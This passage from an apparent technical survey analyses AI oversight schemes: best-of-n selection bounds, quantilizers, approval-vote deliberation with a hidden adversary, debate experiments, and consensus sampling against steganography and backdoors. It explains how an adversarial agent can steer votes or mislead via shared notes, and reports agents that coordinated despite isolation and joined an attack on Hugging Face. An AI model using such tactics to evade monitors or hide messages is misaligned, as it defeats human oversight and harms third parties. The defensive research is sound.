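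The theorem doesn't cover drawing new candidates, which is a form of search. Search makes it more likely that some answer passes, whether right or wrong. With Lu's numbers, a wrong answer has a one in four chance of passing each check, so a majority of three checks accepts it 5/32 of the time, or 16%. If passing any one of the three checks is enough, it is accepted 37/64 of the time, or 58%. Resampling until acceptance has the same effect on a question where every sample is wrong, because each new sample gives the checker another chance to make a mistake.

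The theorem also does not guarantee that the usual verdict is correct. A judge that accepts a particular false proof 90% of the time meets the condition, and a majority vote over its calls will accept that proof almost every time. Lu therefore treats the checker's soundness, meaning that it accepts only right answers apart from random error, as a separate assumption that needs its own evidence.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

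The judge's mistakes may also depend on which model wrote the answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. They measured two models' similarity by how often both chose the same option on multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond what their accuracies would predict. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

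Accuracy explains part of this, since a strong model tends both to resemble a strong judge and to deserve a high score. But correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51%.

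Keeping a model from judging its own answers therefore does not fully remove the bias. In the earlier example, if similarity between the models made the checker accept 50% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the ceiling would drop from 97.7% to 94.5%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is consistent with the shared errors Kim and colleagues measured.

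Training can create this resemblance. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) used distillation to fine-tune open models to forecast how companies' product and policy changes would turn out. Over successive rounds of fine-tuning, agreement with the teacher model rose from 10% to 70%, with no matching gain in accuracy on 50 real cases. A student like this would add little as a check on its teacher, so Khedar and colleagues left their system's critic untuned and took it from another model family. Even with this critic, the full system scored no better than the 20% expected from chance, because its stages together exaggerated bad outcomes.

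### How far selection can move a system from its base policy

However bad the checker is, it can only choose from what the base policy produces. Let B be any set of bad outputs, and let P₀(B) be the probability that one sample from the base policy falls in B. The best of n samples can fall in B only if at least one of the n samples does. The probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, so

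P(chosen output is in B) ≤ n × P₀(B).

If one sample in a million is dangerous, the best of 100 is dangerous at most one time in 10,000, even if the checker prefers dangerous outputs. This bound limits the harm from a bad checker but doesn't make the base policy safer. Selection makes the failures that the checker catches less frequent, but it can make those that the checker overrates up to n times as frequent, where n is the number of samples.

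The factor applies to each choice, so it can compound quickly in a long task. If a system picks the best of ten actions at each of ten steps, a harmful plan that needs one particular action at every step could become up to 10¹⁰ times more likely.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an AI around the same kind of bound. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent that maximises a utility function can do damage when the function leaves out something people care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the actions of a base policy by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probability under the base policy. This conditions the base policy on an event of probability q, so no set of actions becomes more than 1/q times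 as likely. With q = 1%, the limit is 100 times, the same as for picking the best of 100 samples.

Resampling until the checker accepts an output also conditions the base policy on that acceptance. This can multiply an output's probability by at most 1/s, where s is the fraction of samples the checker accepts. The limit is 1.14 in the example where the checker accepts 87.5% of samples. A checker that accepts one sample in a thousand could make some bad outputs a thousand times as likely, so a stricter checker helps only if it rejects the right outputs.

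Developers who train language models by reward usually keep them close to a base policy with a penalty on KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes each output than the base policy does. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution, in which each output y has probability

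π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the base policy and R the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times likelier. That is a factor of about 150 for β = 0.2 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

A limit on the divergence alone gives a much weaker guarantee, because the divergence is an average. When no two outputs tie, the best of 100 samples has a divergence of ln 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6. Another policy with the same divergence could raise an output's probability from one in a million to about 31%, while taking the best of 100 can raise it to at most one in 10,000.

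### The objection to staying close to an imitator

All these bounds compare the new policy with the base policy, which for a language model is an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to such an imitator may not prevent behaviour that the people would never show. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but an imitator of that person can't rule it out and takes it 1% of the time. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, and the imitator is close to the person by the measure that its training minimises. Yet the new policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

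The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered so that the person behaves as before until some event that has never happened, then does whatever maximises reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the altered program is only slightly longer, say by Δ bits, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. From the event onward, a policy that switches to maximising reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total. If the reward is imperfect, such a policy may be very harmful.

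More training data helps little. It rules out simple events only as they happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A trained network is not an ideal imitator, so the theorem is a reason for concern but doesn't show how large the problem is. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model by reward, using the open model Mixtral-8x7B as the base policy. The trained model exploited the base policy's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

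The factor-n bound has the same weakness. If an imitator in an unfamiliar situation gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, a bad checker that favors that action will choose it from 100 samples 63% of the time. According to Cohen and colleagues, a limit on total variation distance, the measure in Christiano's definition, is even worse, even when the base policy imitates the trusted one perfectly. A policy within 1% of the trusted one by this measure can take the most damaging action available 1% of the time, however rarely the trusted policy would take it.

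They propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that it doesn't have to spread probability over actions it can't rule out. The exact version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test it.

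## Deliberation among copies

Voting works when good copies give the same answer, and selection works when a checker can tell good answers from bad ones. Many tasks, such as planning the defence of a network, meet neither condition. For these tasks, the copies can deliberate, reading and criticising each other's proposals before the group settles on one.

To make a single decision, Christiano's scheme draws three agents from the base distribution and lets them talk for a while before each proposes an action. The agents then take an approval vote, each marking every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Christiano thought this design was so natural that he didn't know what else to try if every variant of it failed.

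### One adversary among three

Suppose the three agents are separately drawn policies, each adversarial with probability ε, independently of the others.

With ε = 1%, all three agents are benign 97% of the time, and the group then takes a benign action whichever proposal wins. At least two are adversarial with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%, and Christiano gave these groups up as lost. The remaining 2.9% of groups contain exactly one adversary. If q is the chance that a lone adversary's proposal wins, then

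P(bad action) = 3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

which is roughly 3εq plus a term of order ε².

Picking one of the three proposals at random gives q = 1/3 and leaves the failure rate at about 1%, the same as without deliberation. With q = 0.1, the rate falls to about 0.3%. With q = 0, it is 0.03%, the same as for a majority vote among copies that agree. With q = 1, the adversary always wins and the rate rises to 3%, because three draws are more likely to include an adversary than one.

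The rules of the approval vote show how good the agents' judgement has to be. Suppose the two benign agents always approve each other's proposals and the adversary approves only its own. Each benign proposal then has two approvals. The bad proposal has one and loses, unless a benign agent approves it by mistake. One mistake produces a three-way tie, which the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and two mistakes make it the outright winner. If each benign agent makes this mistake independently with probability r, then

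q = r² + 2r(1 − r)/3.

A mistake rate of 14% gives q = 0.1. Above about 41%, q exceeds one third and the vote does worse than a lottery.

Too much caution does less damage. Suppose the benign agents never approve the bad proposal, but approve each other's good ones only half the time. The bad proposal can win only if neither benign agent approves the other's, which happens a quarter of the time. Even then it has to win a three-way tie, so q is about 0.08.

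### Nesting the vote

Christiano hoped that repeating the procedure would turn a small advantage into a large one. Three groups of three can deliberate separately, submit their chosen actions as proposals, and then vote again. With d levels, this takes 3ᵈ agents. If q stays at 0.1, each level multiplies the failure rate by about 0.3.

Gaining reliability this way takes a lot of compute. Starting from a 1% failure rate, it takes six levels and 729 agents to get below one failure in 100,000, the rate required of each call in the thousand-call system. When there is a single right answer to vote on, five independent copies can reach the same rate by voting.

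It's also doubtful that q would stay the same. A bad proposal that reaches the second level has already won a vote among agents who heard the arguments against it, so it is probably more convincing than the average bad proposal. In the last column of the table, the average q is still 0.1, but the benign agents always approve the bad proposal on a tenth of the tasks and never approve it on the others.

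| Levels | Agents | q = 0 | q = 0.1 on every task | q = 1 on a tenth of tasks, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.00003% | 0.10% | 0.86% |
| 3 | 27 | negligible | 0.03% | 2.4% |

On tasks where nobody can recognise the bad proposal, one adversary among the 27 agents can control the result. A builder who tested only groups of three would measure 0.32% in both cases and couldn't tell whether adding levels would help.

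### Good agents have to be able to agree

Christiano gives an example in which no scheme can work. Each agent picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If the agents with good answers have no way to agree with each other, the failure rate stays at 1%.

Adding agents doesn't change this. Three agents will usually propose three different answers. A plurality vote among a thousand agents will pick a winner only by chance, and the bad answer is as likely to win as any of the 99 good ones because nothing in the agents' behaviour distinguishes it from them.

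Conversation can help if two agents with different good plans can settle on one of them. But their agreement is informative only if good agents agree with each other more readily than with a bad one. An agent that accepts any plan with a plausible explanation will also accept the adversary's. (Another approach measures agreement by the probabilities that several models assign to the same output, which requires no conversation.)

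### A stronger adversary

The agents' abilities also have to be roughly equal. In Christiano's extreme case, two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably be unable to prevent a bad outcome. Smaller differences may matter too. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier findings that weaker models can yield to more assertive ones, and that models abandon stated positions after objections that don't justify doing so.

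Even an adversary whose own proposal never wins can influence the result. When the two benign proposals have two approvals each, the adversary can break the tie by approving the worse one. Suppose each benign proposal has a 1% chance of containing an honest mistake that only the adversary can see. A random choice between them picks a flawed proposal 1% of the time, but the adversary can make the group pick a flawed one whenever either has a mistake, about 2% of the time. Benign agents of equal ability could also see the mistake and withhold their approval.

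Because 2.9% of groups contain one adversary, this adds about 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate, as much as the formula's entire failure rate when q = 0. A capable adversary could probably do more damage during the conversation by steering both benign agents towards plans whose flaws they can't see.

Deliberation needs agents of similar ability, but one remedy for shared errors is to mix different models. Combining frontier models with weaker open ones gave the most accurate votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, but in a deliberation the strongest member of a mixed panel may also be the bad one. Agents trained by the same recipe are better matched in ability but more likely to make the same errors.

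### Time spent arguing

The agents have to explain their own proposals and criticise each other's within the same time limit, which leaves less time for the task. Christiano didn't know whether anything would make up for this loss.

Anchan and Sen, in their October 2026 model, compare voting copies with a single copy that gets the whole budget. In their illustration, a copy that thinks for b units of time is wrong with probability

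8% + 22% × e⁻ᵇ.

One unit gives an error rate of 16.1%. More thinking lowers it, but never below 8%.

| Use of three units of thinking | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One copy thinks for three units | 9.1% |
| Three copies vote, errors independent | 6.9% |
| Three copies vote, correlation 0.2 | 8.8% |
| Three copies vote, correlation 0.5 | 11.5% |

Even with a very large budget, more thinking can't reduce a single copy's failure rate below 8%, and more copies can't reduce the vote's below the rate of errors the copies share. At that budget, under the common-shock law, the vote fails less often than the single copy if the correlation is below about 0.5. Anchan and Sen chose the numbers to illustrate the trade-off and didn't measure them on a model.

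Their comparison leaves out the time copies spend talking, and including it puts the copies at a greater disadvantage. If each of the three spends half its time arguing, it has only half a unit left for the problem, and its error rate rises to 21.3%. An independent vote among three such copies is wrong 11.7% of the time. Arguing would have to remove more than 40% of those errors to match three copies that spent all their time on the problem and voted without talking.

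### A plan that the others can continue

Choosing a sequence of actions raises a further problem, because a good action may make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three agents each make a twenty-step plan for moving a company's data to a safer server, and the group votes for the first step of agent A's plan. If A fails later, B and C don't know what should come next. They also can't tell whether a strange action is sabotage or a necessary step.

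Voting again before each action doesn't fix this, because only A can propose actions that fit what the group has already done. The first vote in effect gives one agent the other 19 decisions. An adversary that behaves well at the start would win that vote about a third of the time, so the chance that an adversary ends up in control returns to ε.

Christiano concluded that the agents need a shared working state. For any private plan or notes that one agent could produce, the group must be able to develop a joint version that serves the same purpose, so that any of them can continue the work. He thought it would also be enough if each pair could establish such a state, provided that the third agent could arbitrate if one of the pair later failed.

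Handing over a plan loses information, and the losses add up. Anchan and Sen describe the loss at each handover by a number h, which for small values is close to the extra chance of failure it causes. A chain of L steps with a handover between each pair of steps succeeds with probability at most

e^(−(L − 1)h).

If h = 0.02, a chain of 100 steps succeeds at most 14% of the time, however reliable the vote at each step. A chain of a million steps requires an h of about one in a million or less. MAKER could achieve this because a few short lists recorded the position of every disk.

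Anchan and Sen also tested handovers on a less tidy task, in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, kept the running balance of a ledger. Some entries reversed a transaction from three to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by its number. An agent that took over between the two entries had to get the amount from its predecessor's note. On ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, a chain of agents that each handled five steps and left a note was more accurate than a single agent that carried the whole history.

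So a written state can preserve enough of the work, at least when the important facts are amounts and reference numbers. But the agents in this test worked one after another and didn't have to merge competing plans, and none of them was trying to mislead the next. A shared state makes misleading other agents easier, because a false statement in the common notes becomes a premise for every agent that reads them.

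### Debate compared with voting

Most experiments use a simpler procedure called multi-agent debate. Several copies answer a question, read each other's responses, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote on the revised answers decides the result. There is usually no adversary, and most questions have one right answer. These experiments therefore test whether conversation makes copies more accurate, which is only part of what Christiano's scheme needs.

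Choi and colleagues separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting by comparing five copies that voted immediately with five that debated first, on the seven benchmarks described earlier.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds, then vote | 71.1% | 67.9% |
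| Five rounds, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate did not beat the vote for either model, and longer debates did worse. In the debates shown in the table, every copy read all the others' responses. Letting each copy read only some of the others' responses gave similar results after two rounds. When a central copy combined the responses, accuracy after two rounds fell to 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama, which was lower than the accuracy of one copy working alone.

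Much of Qwen's result comes from one benchmark of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's averages were nearly the same, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. For Llama, the vote still scored higher without the arithmetic questions, averaging 69.7% against 67.2% for debate.

Debate did slightly better than voting on some tasks. On 272 professional medicine questions, Qwen scored 80.5% with debate and 79.4% with voting, a difference of three questions. When the copies were given roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%. With three copies of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the two methods differed by no more than about two points on each of four benchmarks.

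Choi and colleagues also found that earlier studies may have favoured debate partly because it made the final answers easier for a program to extract. The program can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form. With the extraction method from a 2023 debate study by Du and colleagues, two rounds of debate scored 75.3% on school mathematics and the vote scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to put the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%.

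The experiments provide little evidence about tasks with many good answers, where deliberation is most needed. In the only such test, the copies summarised 30 news articles in three sentences each. Up to three rounds of debate hardly changed the summaries' scores, which measured their overlap in words and phrases with reference summaries.

### Why debate might leave beliefs unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model that represents a copy's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an answer, and the share of balls of that colour is the probability that the copy gives that answer. After each round, the copy adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

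Suppose the urn has S balls, a share p of which stand for the right answer, and that all n copies start with the same urn. On average, np of the n answers in a round are right. The expected share of right balls after the round is then

(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can move towards or away from the right answer, but the average over many debates doesn't move. The proof covers identical copies that all read each other's output. If each copy reads only some of the others, the result may not hold exactly.

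Debate can still make the final vote less accurate. For example, if five copies each have an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, each copy is right 60% of the time, and an immediate vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, each copy is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because the copies have all updated on the same five answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

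The theorem assumes that copies respond only to the number of answers of each kind, so an answer with a valid proof counts the same as a wrong answer with a confused explanation. In Christiano's scheme, the benign agents are supposed to tell these apart. The theorem shows that debate doesn't help if copies ignore each other's arguments, but it can't show whether they do ignore them.

The measurements support the martingale model only in part. When Choi and colleagues ran the next round of several logic debates five times each, average accuracy stayed within about two points of its previous value. But in the main experiment, the average Qwen copy's accuracy on logic questions fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. On arithmetic, a copy working alone was right 81% of the time, but copies averaged 54% in the first round of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in these cases, which a martingale doesn't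 explain.

The same researchers tried to make the updates favour the correct answer. In one version, a copy that had given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting alone, but this version requires someone who already knows the answer. Two practical versions, which favoured the majority's answer instead, raised two-round debate to about 76%, slightly below voting alone.

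### What models do with a proposed answer

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how a model changes its answer when someone else proposes one. In more than ten million trials on twelve models, the models accepted a proposed answer more readily if they had already assigned it a high probability.

Their example is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose a calculator reports 137. The last digit is right, so the answer passes a quick check that 138 would fail. It will be especially persuasive if the model often makes that mistake by itself. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy that errs in a typical way is more likely to persuade the others. This suggests that q is higher among copies than among unrelated models, at least for honest errors.

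Kawada and Kellis describe the change with a formula for the odds between the proposed answer and another one:

new odds = (old odds)ʷ × strength of the evidence.

A model that updates by the rules of probability has w = 1. On arithmetic questions, the nine models measured had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave too little weight to their prior beliefs. Suppose a model assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137, and then receives evidence that favours 137 by three to one. With w = 1, it would still favour 127 by three to one. With w = 0.4, its initial odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to one, and the evidence is enough to make it switch to 137.

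Models also used answers they had judged to be wrong. On problems with logical constraints, they adopted 93–100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. The arithmetic trials presented proposals as tool outputs or statements from a user, so copies in a debate might behave differently. But if the finding holds for debate, it favours Christiano's approval vote over ordinary debate, because the vote counts each model's verdict on a proposal, while a debate uses its revised answer, which may not follow that verdict.

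### Auditing the reasoning

A separate model can also compare the copies' arguments. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits each copy's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches where the copies start to disagree. At each branch, an auditor model sees the shared reasoning up to that point and the next few steps of each alternative, and chooses the best-supported alternative.

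In an example about sharing pizzas, one line of reasoning mixed up the quantities for different pizza sizes, and another counted Kate, who wasn't part of the group. Both errors were easy to see at the step where the copies diverged, and the system picked the right answer even though most copies had missed it.

Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples that contained both a right and a wrong branch. They included cases where the majority was right and cases where it was wrong, to keep the auditor from treating popularity as evidence. Across four ways of organising the copies and four benchmarks, auditing scored an average of about 3.2 percentage points higher than a majority vote. When the copies had debated school mathematics problems, for example, auditing scored 87.4%, compared with 83.5% for a majority vote.

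The gain depends on how often the auditor overrules a majority that was right.

| School mathematics problems | Auditor is right | Ordinary judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.3% | 89.6% |
| Majority is wrong, but some copy is right | 65.4% | 6.7% |

The auditor loses 2.7% of the problems that a vote would get right and recovers 65% of those in the second row. It therefore gets more problems right than the vote if there is more than about one problem of the second kind for every 24 of the first. An ordinary language-model judge that reads the complete solutions would need more problems of the second kind than of the first to beat the vote, and it didn't reliably do so in the main experiments. On AMC, a harder mathematics competition, the auditor recovered 82% of the second kind, but the percentages suggest that there were only about a dozen such problems.

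These results show that arguments can contain information that a count of answers loses, a possibility the urn model excludes. Still, the gains come from small models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and they shrink as the models improve. On school mathematics after a debate, auditing added 3.7 points for a 3-billion-weight Llama model and 0.4 points for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The auditor can't help when every copy follows the same wrong reasoning. Yang and colleagues also didn't test a copy that argued to deceive the auditor, so the experiments don't measure q for an adversary.

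### Newer models

There is little evidence from current frontier models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, published in September 2026, uses three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and a group of models from different developers. The models debate open-ended questions of opinion in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone, and the researchers record whether each model changes its position. Because these questions have no answer key, the study can show whether debate brings models closer together but not whether it makes them more accurate.

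No published test appears to compare the accuracy of debate and voting on the frontier models of 2026. The nearest evidence is an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues, which Anchan and Sen summarise. It includes GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. On almost every task, self-consistency, a plain plurality vote, beat six automated systems for organising several agents, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of these systems did little more than voting.

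The exception was a task that buried investors' transactions in long price tables. An expert divided the work so that separate agents extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, and GPT-5's score rose from 57.0% with self-consistency to 96.5%. The automated systems gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. The agents helped by dividing up a long document, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would benefit from debating a shared answer.

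### When copies coordinate

Communication can also spread bad behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, running on several models, exchanged over 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. It reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

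The formula for the approval vote assumes that benign agents stay benign during the conversation. Suppose a lone adversary wins over one of the other two agents 5% of the time. With ε = 1%, about 0.15% of groups then go from one bad agent to two, which is five times the 0.03% that start with two or more. Copies that vote without talking avoid this risk, but they cannot negotiate an answer when there are many good ones.

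## Consensus sampling across several models

A language model can compute how likely it would have been to write any given text, including text written by another model. Comparing these probabilities can therefore show whether models agree, even if they don't communicate or give the same answer. If one model writes a plan that a second model would have written with about the same probability, the plan probably doesn't serve a purpose that only the first model has.

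*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turned this idea into an algorithm for harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output. Its main example is steganography, which hides a message in an ordinary-looking text or image. Some schemes provably leave no trace that an inspector could detect from the image alone. But a model that hides a message gives the resulting image a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

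### The algorithm

The builder supplies k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The builder also sets a limit of R rounds. In each round, the algorithm

1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it,
2. asks all k models how probable that output is,
3. accepts the output with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all k.

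If it rejects the output, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, returning no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. Models A and B are safe and split their probability between two good outputs, g1 and g2. Model C usually returns a bad output, b.

| Output | A | B | C | Mean of all three | Mean of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.25 | 68% |
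| g2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 75% |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0 | 0% |

A randomly chosen model returns b 30% of the time, but the algorithm never returns it because two of the three models give b a probability of zero. Each round returns g1 a quarter of the time, g2 a quarter of the time and nothing half the time, so the probability that the algorithm abstains after R rounds is 0.5ᴿ, which is 50% for one round and under 1% for seven. Model C gives g1 a probability of zero, which lowers g1's chance of being accepted but doesn't rule it out.

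### The bound on risk

Let U be any set of bad outputs, and call the probability that a model produces one of them the model's risk. Nobody has to list U in advance. Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(bad output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The proof considers one round of the algorithm, which draws an output y with probability equal to the mean of all k models' probabilities for y. The algorithm then accepts y with probability equal to the ratio given above. Multiplying these two probabilities cancels the mean over all k models, so the round returns y with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest model probabilities for y.

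That mean is no larger than the mean over any other s models, including the s with the lowest risk. Summing over every output in U shows that each round returns a bad output with probability at most the average risk of those s models. There are at most R rounds, so the total probability of returning a bad output is at most R times that average.

If the safest s of the k models have an average risk of one in a million, the algorithm with ten rounds returns a bad output at most once in 100,000 times, whatever the other k − s models do. This holds even though the builder can't tell which models are the safest. Picking the best of n samples can also multiply risk by n, but it starts from the risk of the base policy rather than the average risk of the safest s models.

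A bad model can still raise the failure rate. Suppose A and B return b 1% of the time and g otherwise, while C always returns b. Picking a model at random gives b 34% of the time. A round of consensus sampling accepts b 1% of the time and g 49.5% of the time, so about 2% of accepted answers are bad. This is double the rate of A and B, because C makes the good answer less likely to be accepted. In general, if a round accepts an answer with probability Z, the risk is at most 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, however many rounds are run. Kalai and colleagues also show that no method that always answers can guarantee a smaller multiple for every possible set of s safe models.

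Consensus sampling achieves roughly what deliberation was meant to achieve for Christiano's problem. When one of three separately trained models is adversarial, the chance that its bad output is selected is at most R times the benign models' own risk, which may be practically zero. Groups with two or more adversaries can still fail, as they can in a majority vote, but unlike a majority vote, consensus sampling doesn't require the task to have a single right answer.

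The builder has to choose s correctly. If two of the three models always return b and s is still 2, the only output the algorithm can return is b. If the two bad models always return different bad outputs, it always abstains.

### The copyright method it came from

The algorithm extends a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). The method splits the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities.

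Suppose two models have each memorised a different work. Each recites its work half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text, with the same distribution for both models. Each model is very unlikely to produce the other's work, so the smaller of the two probabilities is practically zero for both works, and the combined model writes only ordinary text. This corresponds to consensus sampling with k = 2 and s = 1.

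In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two images to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, until the copies made up about 2% of the training set. A model trained on the full set reproduced both images. They then sampled from this model but rejected any image to which it assigned a much higher probability than either of two other models, each trained on half of the data. This removed 3.5% of the samples, and none of the 2,000 images they kept matched the two added ones.

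Vyas and colleagues could ensure that the two models had different faults because they chose the training data for each, but nobody can do this when the origin of a fault is unknown.

### Overlap and abstention

The algorithm can answer only if the safe models would often produce the same outputs. The overlap of a set of models measures this:

overlap = sum over outputs y of the smallest probability that any model in the set gives y.

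The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 if the models have no possible output in common. For two models, it equals one minus their total variation distance, the measure used in Christiano's definition. The overlap of A and B in the first example is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

With two safe models and one bad one, the second-smallest probability for any output is at least the smaller of the two safe ones, because only the bad model can fall below both. The mean of the two smallest is therefore at least half of that smaller safe probability. Adding up over all outputs shows that Z is at least half the overlap, so

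P(abstain) = (1 − Z)ᴿ ≤ (1 − overlap/2)ᴿ.

For A and B, the bound is 0.55ᴿ, slightly above the true value, 0.5ᴿ. If the overlap were 0.2, the bound would be 0.9ᴿ and would take 44 rounds to fall below 1%.

For larger groups of k models, of which s are safe and k − s are bad, Kalai and colleagues replace overlap/2 with an overlap divided by s. Only k − s + 1 of the safe models need to overlap, and these can be the ones that match best. If only one model in the group is bad, two similar safe models are enough.

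The abstention bound requires a safe majority, but the risk bound doesn't. Suppose two models are safe, two are bad, and s = 2. If the bad models give zero probability to everything the safe ones produce, the two smallest probabilities are zero for every output, so the system always abstains and does no harm. This can also happen with a safe majority if the safe models' outputs don't overlap, because each safe model gives zero probability to what the others produce.

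### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random 64-bit strings. One safe source set each bit to 1 with probability 50%, and the other with probability 52%. The unsafe source hid an m-bit secret at fixed positions and filled in the rest at random. A string counted as bad if it contained the secret. They ran 20,000 trials for each of several secret lengths, with one to five rounds.

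Longer secrets were easier to suppress. If we ignore the slight bias of the second source, the formulas above imply that 2/(2ᵐ + 1) of answers carry the secret. That is 67% for a one-bit secret and 0.8% for an eight-bit one. Picking a source at random would give 67% and 34%. The algorithm can't help with a one-bit secret because a fair string carries the right bit half the time.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that the third source made, though they looked normal. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one.

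| Rounds R | Abstained | Expected from 0.5ᴿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

With only 30 prompts, finding no bad images is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and the abstention rates are close enough to the expected ones. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check because the adversary was simple. It was easy to catch because it gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to every other.

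The safe sources were also unusually favourable, because both drew from the same ordinary Janus distribution and so overlapped completely. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works on real image probabilities, but it provides no evidence about how much separately trained models overlap.

### Bad outputs that the models share

If all k models are identical, the mean of the s smallest probabilities equals the mean of all k, so the algorithm always accepts the first draw and returns the base distribution. Sampling repeatedly from one network this way therefore doesn't lower its failure rate, even when the failures are random and a majority vote could have corrected them.

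Consensus sampling helps only where bad outputs differ between models. If three models each return a different bad output 1% of the time, the other two models give that output zero probability, so the algorithm never returns it. If all three return the same bad output 1% of the time, the algorithm still returns it 1% of the time.

Consensus sampling also doesn't help in Christiano's example, where one of 100 answers is bad. If every agent picks an answer at random each time, the agents have identical distributions and the failure rate stays at 1%. If training randomly fixes one answer for each agent, at least two of three agents agree only 3% of the time, and the algorithm abstains otherwise. Even when agents agree, their shared answer is bad 1% of the time.

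Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden fault that a certain prompt triggers, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and some jailbreaks already work on many models.

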